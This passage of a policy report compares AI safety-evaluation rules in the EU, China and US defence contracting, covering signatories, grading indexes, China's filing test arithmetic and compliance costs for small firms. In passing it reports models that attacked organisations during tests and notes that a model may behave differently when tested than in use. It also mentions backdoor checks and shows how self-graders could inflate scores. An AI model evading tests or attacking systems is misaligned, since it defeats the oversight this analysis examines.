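OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories to the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act, but refusing would also suit a company that simply wanted fewer commitments. Meta must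 still obey the Act.

The safety chapter asks for much more than California does. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the steps:

- The developer finalises its safety framework at least two weeks before launch and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.
- It identifies the model's systemic risks, tests for them and compares the results with risk levels it has defined in advance. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.
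- Before release it submits a report on the model, covering the risks, the evaluations, any outside assessments and the safeguards.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that every developer must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It considers the chapter far more demanding than existing industry practice. But each developer sets its own acceptable level of risk. Setting that level in advance prevents a developer from raising it after seeing the result, but the developer can still choose a lenient level at the start.

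The public sees very little of what developers report to the AI Office. Developers have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, and only as far as needed to reduce risk. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reports are excellent or poor, and they can't judge how well a company has followed the Code from the fact that it signed.

### The Commission's first demands

In late August 2026, within a month of the Commission receiving its new powers, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which are legally binding and can precede an investigation. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. The first set concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and the Commission didn't name the recipients. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published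 summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance.

Several news reports combined the two sets, which could suggest that Brussels had questioned 30 companies about dangerous models. The number of companies that received safety questions isn't public. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests.

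Whether a company received a request doesn't indicate whether it broke the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). As of 11 October, the Commission was reviewing the replies and had announced no finding, fine or order.

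If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission is building secure test environments for this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and in extreme cases it could restrict a model or have it withdrawn. These powers go well beyond California's under SB 53. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so for now the strictest expectations apply to the newest models.

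### Have the rules kept models out of Europe?

Nobody has publicly shown that the Act's evaluation duties have kept a frontier model out of the EU, though companies often warn that Europeans will lose access to new models if rules are strict. Etailment reports that the Commission declined in September to discuss which models were available in the EU.

In the best-known earlier case, Meta said in July 2024 that it would keep its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its complaint was mainly about privacy law and the use of Europeans' data for training, rather than the Act, whose duties for such models were still a year away.

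A model can also be unavailable in Europe for reasons that originate elsewhere. A customer in Lyon who lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model under the US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 might have wrongly blamed the EU.

To show that an evaluation duty delayed a model's launch, a researcher would need evidence that the model was otherwise ready, that the company held it back to finish the required work, and that no privacy dispute, shortage of computing power or commercial plan explained the delay. Companies have that evidence but rarely publish it. CSET expects few developers to train a separate model for Europe because of the cost. Launching the same model there a few months late would be much cheaper, so delayed launches are the form of market exit to watch for.

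Virkkunen worries more about the opposite problem. She told reporters that competition might push companies to sell products they hadn't tested enough.

### Can an outsider check the conclusion?

To check a claim that a model is safe to release, a reader needs to know which version the developer tested, how hard it tried to draw out dangerous abilities, what result would have stopped the release, and what the result was. Ideally, an independent tester would also have repeated the tests.

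The published reports vary in how much outsiders can check. Readers of Anthropic's trial on biological weapons can see how much the model helped, but they can't rerun a trial that needs recruited participants and expert graders. OpenAI described its substitute tests for GPT-5.3-Codex but also relied on internal experts whose reasoning nobody outside could examine. Google disclosed even less about Deep Think, mentioning additional evaluations without publishing them at the time.

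The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest outside assessment. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The table gives each company's overall score (4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C) and its grades in two of the six areas.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
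| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire ranked in the top five. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but the questionnaire also gave reviewers evidence they couldn't find elsewhere, so some companies may have received low grades because they didn't answer. The reviewers also chose their own weights. The index is best read as informed opinion about what companies disclose, and it doesn't measure how dangerous their models are.

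Its specific criticisms are more useful than the grades. The reviewers found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a deployment without the executives' consent. xAI has thresholds but no procedure that ties a breach to a decision about release. At a company with gaps like these, even an excellent evaluation might not affect whether a model is released.

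Dean Ball, a policy analyst and the adviser to the Carnegie project who now works at OpenAI, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best tests, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the standards loose. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but objects to letting the regulated companies write them. Loose standards would be easier to defend if someone independent checked the results.

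Even with better disclosure, a developer could file an accurate test result that misleads, because a model may behave differently when tested than in use.

### Smaller frontier developers

If capacity were the main obstacle, smaller frontier developers would do clearly worse than the largest ones. Their policies do look somewhat less complete. METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting a release. It found an average of 6.25 elements in the four policies from companies with a smaller role in frontier AI, and 8 in the eight from companies with a larger role.

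| Smaller developers | Elements (of 9) | Larger developers | Elements (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 9 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | 9 each |
| Magic | 7 | Amazon | 8 |
| Naver | 5 | xAI | 6 |
| Cohere | 4 | NVIDIA | 5 |

The element that requires the most skill is a commitment to testing that doesn't underestimate what the model can do. Three of the four smaller developers lacked it, but so did xAI and NVIDIA, which could easily pay for the expertise. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had all nine elements.

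Four companies are too few to support a general conclusion, and two of them are hardly small. Naver is one of South Korea's biggest internet companies, and G42 has wealthy backers. Only Magic and Cohere resemble start-ups, and neither is comparable to the twelve-person hiring firm. METR recorded what the policies contained in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and didn't measure whether the companies followed them.

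The *AI Safety Index* adds three developers much smaller than Google or Meta: Mistral, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Mistral came last, and the reviewers told it to publish a full safety framework. But Mistral signed the EU's Code, so the AI Office may hold a framework that the reviewers never saw. Z.ai scored higher than xAI, which has far more money, but the index attributes the ratings of all three Chinese companies in the index largely to the rules they work under at home.

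## What happened in China, where small developers must pass a test before launch?

The Chinese rules behind those ratings also apply to start-ups with a handful of staff. Before a start-up opens a chatbot to the public, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, must accept its filing. Some cities now coach companies through the filing, and at least one pays companies whose filings are accepted. China is therefore a large real-world example of a mandate combined with public support, though nobody designed it as an experiment.

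### Who has to file

The 2023 measures cover generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The fullest English account of what this means in practice is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The phrase generally means products open to the public, including ordinary chatbots and image generators. Some industry insiders said officials read it broadly enough to include a few products meant only for businesses.

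Peking University's registration form for AI projects on campus collects the kind of facts that determine what a developer must do before launch. It records whether the users are the developers, one department, the whole university or the public. It also records whether the team trained its own model or fine-tuned someone else's, and whether that underlying model has a filing.

If the twelve-person hiring firm were Chinese and sold its ranking software only to employers, the rule probably wouldn't apply to it. The firm would be covered if it also offered job seekers a free career-advice chatbot.

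A small developer would face two filing systems. The older one, for recommendation algorithms, dates from March 2022 and lets a company file up to ten working days after launch. Bit Wise's sources considered it largely a formality. The second, for generative models, runs in parallel and involves a real test.

### From the first form to a filing number

Guangzhou's official filing guide sets out the second system in six steps:

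1. The company reports to the provincial office of the CAC and receives the form.
2. It prepares its documents, including a service agreement, a privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses the model, writes up the results and creates test accounts for the officials.
4. It submits everything to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is satisfied, it forwards the case to the CAC in Beijing. If not, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
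6. The CAC repeats the review. It either issues a filing number or sends the company back to the start.

The company must give officials one account with its content filters on and another with them off, so they can see how much of the good behaviour comes from the model and how much from the filters.

The first detailed rules for the assessment in step 3 were in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. They let a company assess itself or hire an outside assessor, unlike New York City's hiring law, which requires an auditor. A company that assessed itself needed signatures from its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side. The legal representative could sign in two capacities, so two people were enough. The independent check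 comes from the state, although some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC hands its own testing to agencies it doesn't name.

A product that calls an already filed model, for example through an API, goes through a lighter process called registration. Local offices handle these cases rather than the national regulator, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The Guangzhou guide does not require a safety assessment report for these products, but it still lists test questions, blocked keywords and test accounts among the materials.

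### The arithmetic of the test

The current test comes from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in what a model might write. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, and the other 14 cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and errors in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company taking the test builds three banks of questions and draws random samples from them.

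| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 for a check by people, 1,000 for a check by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

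People must read at least 1,600 answers, which would take about 53 hours at two minutes each. A twelve-person firm could manage that. Checking the training data takes longer, because someone must check at least 4,000 items by hand, of which 96% must be clean. Software must also check a tenth of the whole collection, of which 98% must be clean. The firm also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. It should update that list every week and the question banks every month.

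Two invented models show how the marks work.

| Check | Needed to pass | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers among 1,000, judged by people | At least 900 | 930 | 985 |
| Clean answers among 1,000, judged by software | At least 900 | 915 | 980 |
| Refusals among 300 questions to refuse | At least 285 | 288 | 299 |
| Refusals among 300 questions to answer | At most 15 | 12 | 24 |
| Result | | Passes | Fails |

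Model B produces far less risky content than Model A, but it fails because it refuses 8% of legitimate questions. Perhaps its keyword filter blocks every question that names an ethnic group. The limit on refusals rules out the easiest way to pass, which would be to decline anything that sounds political. The third question bank has to include questions on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model must be able to discuss these subjects acceptably.

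A company that grades its own model has some room to inflate the score. Suppose a model gives clean answers to 89% of a 2,000-question bank. A random half of the bank would show 90% or more about once in eleven draws, so a company that drew five samples and reported the best would reach the 90% mark more than a third of the time. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. If a developer used the same questions for both, the retest would mostly measure whether the model had memorised them.

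Officials can catch both tricks by using test accounts and asking their own questions. But to check the training data, they depend on the company's records, so formal compliance is easier with the data rules than with the rules on the model's answers.

### What changed in the national standard

The 2025 standard keeps the question banks and pass marks of the 2024 document. It merges two software checks, one using keywords and the other a classifier, into a single check. It also adds rules for models that run on a phone and requires a search for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

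Some requirements have softened, at least on paper. The 95% and 5% refusal thresholds were in the main text in 2024 but now appear only in an appendix of reference methods. Labelling rules that cover all 31 risks were compulsory and are now optional. The State Administration for Market Regulation also issued the whole text as a recommended standard. These changes probably matter little to a company launching a chatbot, because the officials who decide on its filing can still hold it to the recommended thresholds.

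Two provisions of the 2024 document are missing from the standard's main chapters. One required anyone building on another company's model to choose a filed one. The other told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The second provision never had a test attached, so its omission didn't affect the pass marks, but it was the only part of the document that dealt with the dangers that the American and European frontier rules focus on.

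Several companies that must pass the test helped draft it. The standard credits Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, along with younger developers such as MiniMax and ModelBest.

### What a pass leaves untested

The questions in the officials' own tests are secret, but the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected content control to be the main concern. The published standard suggests the same priority. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) describes this family of standards as a response to the leadership's worry that AI tools will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

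The test also covers nonpolitical subjects, including obscenity, discrimination, privacy and defamation, so a pass gives some evidence about how a model handles each of them. None of the 31 entries explicitly covers weapons, hacking or loss of control, though an assessor could include some questions about them under terrorism or national security.

The test scores a model on its average across all questions, even for the risks it names. Only 20 of the 2,000 or more questions must cover endangering another person's health, so a model that answered all 20 dangerously would lose about one percentage point. A 90% pass mark may be tolerable for mild rudeness, where one bad answer in ten does limited harm, but it means little for instructions that could kill someone.

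A chatbot could meet every threshold in the Chinese standard and still give its users the same advantage Claude gave participants in Anthropic's biological weapons trial. A filing number is good evidence that a model usually avoids certain kinds of text, but very weak evidence about whether it has dangerous capabilities.

### Registration or licence?

Scholars disagree about how much power the filing gives the state. According to lawyers cited by Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, many companies only have to register their security assessments with local offices and do not need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators did not accept filings until they "felt satisfied with the safety and security of the models".

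For a public chatbot with its own model, Sheehan's description fits the evidence better. Under Guangzhou's guide, officials test the model twice before it receives a number, and Bit Wise's interviewees described several rounds of testing and retraining. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and apply again. But a small company with little cash might see little difference between being refused and repeatedly having to revise and reapply.

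Zhang's description fits the lighter route better, because a company that only calls a filed model doesn't have to submit an assessment report. Practice has also varied. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests, and said the procedure could change within three months. Their accounts are more than two years old.

### How many services have filed

The regulator's counts have risen steadily. Bit Wise gives 190 filed models for August 2024. Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025) put the count above 700 in December 2025. Digital Policy Alert gives exact totals for the end of February 2026 and records another 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April. The other totals in the table are calculated from these figures.

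| Date | Filed | Registered | Filings per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – | 16 (since August 2023) |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | 34 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 | 24 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 36 |

The pace roughly doubled after the first year and has been fairly stable since, averaging 30 a month in the first four months of 2026. Hundreds of services have reached the public despite the mandatory test before launch.

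These counts can't show what share of developers complied. In May 2024 the Chinese outlet 36kr estimated that 305 models existed and about 45% had been filed. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch. Excluding those 60, and assuming none had been filed, would raise the share to about 56%. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) gives a larger total for July 2025, about twice the number of filings five months later. But that total may include models that no public service uses, which don't need to be filed.

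The government publishes only successful applications, so its figures omit start-ups that gave up after a third round of testing or never applied. Bit Wise thought that some companies would turn to business customers, or launch abroad while they waited for approval in China. Both choices would be lawful, but the counts wouldn't distinguish these companies from ones that never had a product. The counts also don't separate small companies from large ones.

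### Unfiled products and the 2026 campaign

On 30 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced a campaign against abuses of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026). On 6 July it published the results of the first phase. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) puts the total removed at more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents.

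That is about ten times the number of services that had ever filed or registered, but the notice doesn't show that most Chinese developers ignore the rule. The Chinese summary by the law firm Merits & Tree lists failure to file or register as one of several targets, alongside weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. The summary gives no breakdown by violation, so the number of cases about missing filings is unknown. If they were a tenth of the total, there would have been about as many unfiled products as filed and registered ones, but if they were a hundredth, there would have been only 140.

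What happened to the 14,000 is also uncertain. MLex writes that China "removed" them, but the Chinese verb in the notice, *chuzhi*, is closer to "dealt with" and could include an order to fix a fault. The published totals count products, posts and accounts, and don't show how many companies paid a fine.

An earlier campaign dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in its first phase, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. The fourfold increase could mean that there were more violations, that there were more products to inspect or that local offices searched more thoroughly. Merits & Tree lists several local efforts to strengthen such searches. Beijing's office combined platforms' own checks with patrols and technical screening, and Jiangsu's opened a special channel for complaints.

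An unfiled chatbot is at least easier to spot than an unaudited hiring tool in New York. A live product must prominently display its model's name and its filing or registration number, so a user or competitor can notice when the number is missing. Huawei has added a check of filings to its app store, Merits & Tree reports. A developer without a number may therefore lose access to customers before any official has heard of it. In the model above, the app store's check raises the chance of being caught with almost no effort from the regulator. The check can't do much about a service that people reach through an ordinary website.

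### Money and advice from the cities

Since December 2025, a company in Chongqing has been entitled to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) when it obtains its first generative AI filing from the national regulator. The award is part of a software industry support package from Chongqing's Economic and Information Commission (2025) that runs until the end of 2027. The package also covers 20% of the computing bills of companies that develop AI agents or digital twins, up to 1 million yuan a year.

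A company receives the award only after its filing succeeds, so one that can't afford a tester today must find the money elsewhere. A success payment mostly changes the decisions of companies that were already close to complying. In the earlier invented example, a firm with a 50% chance of success faced a cost of $250,000 for trying and $220,000 for not trying. A $70,000 prize is worth $35,000 to that firm on average, which lowers its cost of trying to $215,000, so it now tries to comply. For a firm with a 20% chance of success, trying costs $310,000 and the prize is worth only $14,000, so the firm still evades.

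Beijing instead offers developers one-to-one guidance, which officials said at a February 2026 press conference had cut the average filing time from four months to two. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that the city had helped 54 models to file and 43 products to register, out of 216 filed models in all. For the small firm in the earlier delay example, saving two months would be worth about $167,000 in sales, more than twice Chongqing's prize, though only part of those sales would be profit.

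The claim comes from the city that runs the scheme, and it would be stronger if Beijing had said when it starts measuring the time. Guidance before the formal application could shorten the measured period without making the launch any earlier. The mix of applicants may also have changed. A company that fine-tunes a filed model probably has less to fix than one that trained its own, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) counts 109 fine-tuned models among the city's 201 filings in January. Companies and officials had also gained experience by then, and would probably have become faster even without the scheme.

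Other support is more general. Guangzhou publishes its guide and a telephone number for questions. Merits & Tree reports that Wuhan proposed in July 2026 to subsidise what developers of AI agents pay to use models. The subsidy might free some money for testing but isn't tied to it. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the national regulator, said in August 2024 that it would streamline the filing and reduce companies' costs. According to one of Bit Wise's lawyers, the regulator was struggling with the number of applications at the time.

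### When support, enforcement and demand grow together

Filings rose by more than 670 between August 2024 and April 2026. In the same period, the cities added support, the regulator campaigned against unfiled products, and the market grew. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months. Any one of these changes could have increased filings, and how much each contributed can't be determined from the national totals.

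The growth in start-ups is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that a mandate drives small companies away. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most of the 55,000 companies have evidently not filed or registered anything. They may sell to businesses, be too new to have a product, or be breaking the rule.

The timing is slightly more informative. Most of the rise in the monthly pace came before Chongqing's award and the 2026 campaign began, so neither can explain it. Beijing's guidance might explain some of the rise, but the number of models it helped, 54, is small compared with the 558 filed nationally between August 2024 and the end of 2025.

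A researcher could test whether Chongqing's award leads to more filings, because it has a start date and a fixed sum, and provincial offices publish filings as they accept them. The test would compare the city's monthly filings before and after December 2025 with those of similar cities that pay nothing. It would have to exclude companies that opened a Chongqing subsidiary only to collect the money. Finding out whether the models were any safer would still require testing them.

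### Is building on a filed model compliance or avoidance?

Beijing's figures suggest that most products in the system rely on another model's filing. In January 2026 the city had 201 filed models and 147 registered products. Only 92 of those 348 were independently developed models. The other 256, almost three-quarters, were fine-tuned from filed models or registered as applications.

An existing base model is probably the most useful help available to a small developer, and it comes mainly from other developers. The model's owner has built the question banks, checked the training data and gone through the state's tests, so a start-up that calls the model unchanged doesn't need the capacity to repeat that work.

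Registration is compliance, because the rules provide this route for such products. A company that gives up a plan to train its own model in order to escape the full test is avoiding the requirement, but in a fairly harmless way. In the EU workaround, the hiring firm lets an agency sell its software, which moves the duty to a company that may not understand the system. In China, the company that built the model still has to test it, and the public gets a product built on a model that has passed.

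The original test does not cover what the start-up adds, such as new instructions, a database of medical advice or a cartoon personality, even though these can change what the model writes. Beijing counts fine-tuned models among its full filings, which suggests that officials treat a change to the model itself as a reason for a new test. Additions that leave the model itself unchanged can go through the lighter route without an assessment report, so whether anyone catches a harmful one depends on how thoroughly the local office uses its test account. A company that fine-tunes a model but registers it as unchanged is evading the rule, and outsiders could not tell from the product's number, which would look like any other.

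## What do small firms do in other fields when they must pass an outside assessment?

Chinese officials test new models themselves, so a start-up there doesn't have to find a private assessor. In many other fields, a small firm must hire an approved outside body and wait its turn. The United States planned such a system for defence contractors, and the European Union introduced one for medical devices. Both later gave firms relief, partly because small firms complained that they couldn't cope. The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, requires no outside assessment before a product goes on sale, but economists have measured how many products disappeared when it took effect.

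### Defence contractors that graded themselves

About 200,000 companies supply the US Defense Department. Roughly three-quarters of them are small businesses, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many hold "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings, which isn't secret but which they can't make public. Since 2017 these companies have had to follow a national cybersecurity standard, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The standard now has 110 requirements, on matters such as who can log in and how the company responds to an attack.

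For eight years the department mostly took contractors' word that they complied. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently comply, and a 2022 review of ten research contractors found violations at all ten. Ten firms are too few to give a national rate. A firm is in violation whether it misses one requirement or 60, so the finding doesn't show how far a typical contractor had overstated its score.

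CyberSheath's *New Report Shows Defense Contractors’ Self-Reported Cybersecurity Scores Are Rising* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors in which reported scores rose, but contractors' own confidence that the scores were accurate fell by 24 points. CyberSheath sells security services to these companies, and a survey of opinions is weaker evidence than an inspection of their networks.

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors met requirements that already applied to them. It has three levels.

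| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Planned assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | By the company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | By the company or, if the information is defence-related, by an accredited outside organisation, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical of that information | 110, plus 24 more | By government assessors, every three years |

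A company without the required level can't win the contract. Level 2 matters most for small firms, because it would have moved many of them from self-assessment to third-party assessment. The assessors would read a company's policies and technical records, interview its employees and test some of its security measures.

The department began with self-assessments in November 2025 and planned to add outside assessments on 10 November 2026, but it suspended this second phase on 13 July, before it began.

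### The bill for a small contractor

The department estimated that a first Level 2 outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000. About $31,000 of this would go to the assessors, and the rest would pay for preparation, documents and staff time. The estimate assumes that the company already meets the 110 requirements, so it leaves out what an unprepared company would have to spend on new systems, encryption and security staff. CSIS considers the assumption reasonable because the duty to meet the requirements is years old.

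SBA (2026), from the federal Small Business Administration, includes that work and puts the total much higher, at up to about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two kinds of firm are otherwise similar, about two-thirds of the higher cost would remain even without an outside assessor. Much of the cost attributed to certification is therefore the cost of security that contractors had already promised to provide.

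At a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026, Lyndon Lattie of SmartCert said his five-person company had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any necessary repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That amount falls between the official figures and comes to nearly $40,000 per employee for a certificate that lasts three years. Under the exit condition in the earlier model, such a company would do better to leave defence work if it earned $50,000 a year from it before this expense. At $100,000 a year it would stay, provided it could raise the cash up front.

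A newcomer has a harder time finding the cash because it must pay for new systems and an assessment before it has won a contract. Contractors with fixed-price contracts have to recover the cost through later bids. An established supplier whose network already complies can bid lower, so the requirement could protect large incumbents even if every firm paid the same fee.

Unclear rules also raise costs. Witnesses at the November hearing said the government marks protected information so inconsistently that companies secure whole packages of documents when only a few pages need protection. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, said she couldn't remove the sensitive parts of an engineering drawing before sending it to a heat-treatment subcontractor, because the subcontractor needs those details.

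Large contractors add to the problem by demanding Level 2 from small suppliers that don't handle protected information, in case they have to share some with them later. These suppliers may not be legally required to meet Level 2, but they can lose the customer if they refuse.

### Too few assessors, and plenty of free advice

GAO reports that by December 2025 the programme had 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. Another 14 organisations had passed the government's security check but were not yet authorised, and 14 more were waiting for that check. If all 28 were authorised, the number of authorised organisations would rise by about 30%.

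Whether this is enough depends on how many companies need an assessment and how soon. Suppose 30,000 needed one within three years. Each of the 92 organisations would have to complete about 109 a year, or two a week. If the 633 assessors worked in teams of three, each team would have to finish nearly one company a week.

The SBA compares more than 120,000 small businesses with "about 100 approved assessors". This overstates the shortage, because those 100 are organisations rather than individuals and many of the small businesses could have assessed themselves. Still, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that experts think the department needs thousands of assessors to shorten waits and lower fees.

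GAO mainly criticized the department for not working out what to do if private assessors couldn't meet demand. Officials said leaders could waive the requirement. But if the department granted waivers whenever assessors were busy, it would soon be relying on contractors' own assurances again. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks.

Small contractors could get a good deal of public help. The table gives participation in three federal schemes in mid-2025.

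| Scheme | What it offers | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Project Spectrum | Free training, tools and advisers who can help write the required security documents | 21,535 companies |
| National Security Agency's collaboration centre | Free threat intelligence and checks for weaknesses in a network | About 1,600 |
| Mentor-Protégé Program | Advice from an experienced contractor | 65 pairs of companies |

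Project Spectrum's total equals about 14% of the small businesses in the defence industry, a wide reach for a voluntary scheme. Industry representatives told GAO that such resources were generally helpful. But the figures count participants, and a company that took a training course may have been no closer to passing. The agency's services meet only some of the requirements, and only in part. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon also offer grants that can pay for CMMC work, but neither the grants nor the other services increase the number of assessors.

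### What happens to a contractor that reports a false score

The US government can sue under the False Claims Act to recover money from contractors that knowingly claim payments they aren't entitled to. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 the companies lacked required security plans, failed to put controls in place and submitted inaccurate assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government did not identify any resulting cyberattack or data breach.

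These remain allegations because the companies settled. The settlement is still large enough to make reporting a false score a serious financial risk, unlike the penalties under New York City's hiring law. But detection is weak, since the alleged conduct lasted almost seven years.

### The suspension

During the suspension, officials may require only self-assessments in new contracts and must remove requirements for outside assessments from existing ones, as National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains. The 110 requirements still apply. The Department of War's *About CMMC* adds that the government will carry out some assessments itself. A company that can't yet meet every Level 2 requirement can sometimes receive a conditional status and 180 days to meet the rest.

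The department set up a task force and asked for comments. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that it had more than 1,100 responses by September, over half supporting the suspension. Companies that dislike a rule have more reason to write in, so this isn't a fair sample of contractors. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October. Lattie told Congress that the task force, too, thinks clearer marking of information offers the best chance of reducing the number of companies that face these costs.

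The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment organisations, does not want the programme cut back. It told the department that nothing can replace outside verification. The inspector general's findings support that argument, though The Cyber AB's role depends on outside verification.

Many contractors seem to have kept working towards certification despite the pause. In a summer 2026 survey by the assessment firm Redspin, 78.2% said they were still pursuing certification or already had it, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed down, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin earns money from certification, and companies already interested in it may have been more likely to respond. Only 10.6% of subcontractors said their large customers had paused the requirement, and three-quarters had heard nothing from them. A small supplier can therefore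 still need a certificate for commercial reasons after the government has stopped requiring one.

The suspension also hurt firms that had prepared early. A company that bought an assessment in June may have spent tens of thousands of dollars on one that a slower competitor no longer needs. If governments often postpone such deadlines, waiting makes sense for a firm with little cash.

### Did small suppliers leave?

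When the Department of War announced the suspension, it said compliance was "forcing innovative companies out of the Defense Industrial Base", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. The department also quotes its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as saying that the requirements drive small businesses away. It cites SBA, whose announcement says that many firms left or considered leaving but doesn't give the number that left or the number that only considered it.

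A fall in the number of suppliers wouldn't by itself show that CMMC had driven firms out. In testimony to the House Small Business Committee, Schwartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis that found the number of companies contracting with the federal government had shrunk significantly since fiscal year 2010. That decline began a decade before CMMC existed, and it affected civilian agencies as well as defence.

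A better test would compare small suppliers that handle protected information with similar ones that don't, before and after November 2025. If the first group shrank faster, certification would be a likely cause. Until someone makes that comparison, the claim that certification drives small suppliers out of defence work is plausible and supported by individual cases, but nobody has measured the rate.

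The comparison with AI is also limited because CMMC examines a company's network, while a safety evaluation examines a product. CMMC uses a published list of 110 requirements, so an unprepared firm can find out what it lacks, but a developer that has to test for dangerous capabilities often has no such list.

### Medical devices: a queue at the assessor's door

The EU's medical-device rules are an example of compulsory outside assessment. The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and requires more clinical evidence than the directives it replaced. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a manufacturer must usually hire a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to examine the manufacturer's quality system and product documents. Only about 20 notified bodies had been approved under the regulation when it began to apply.

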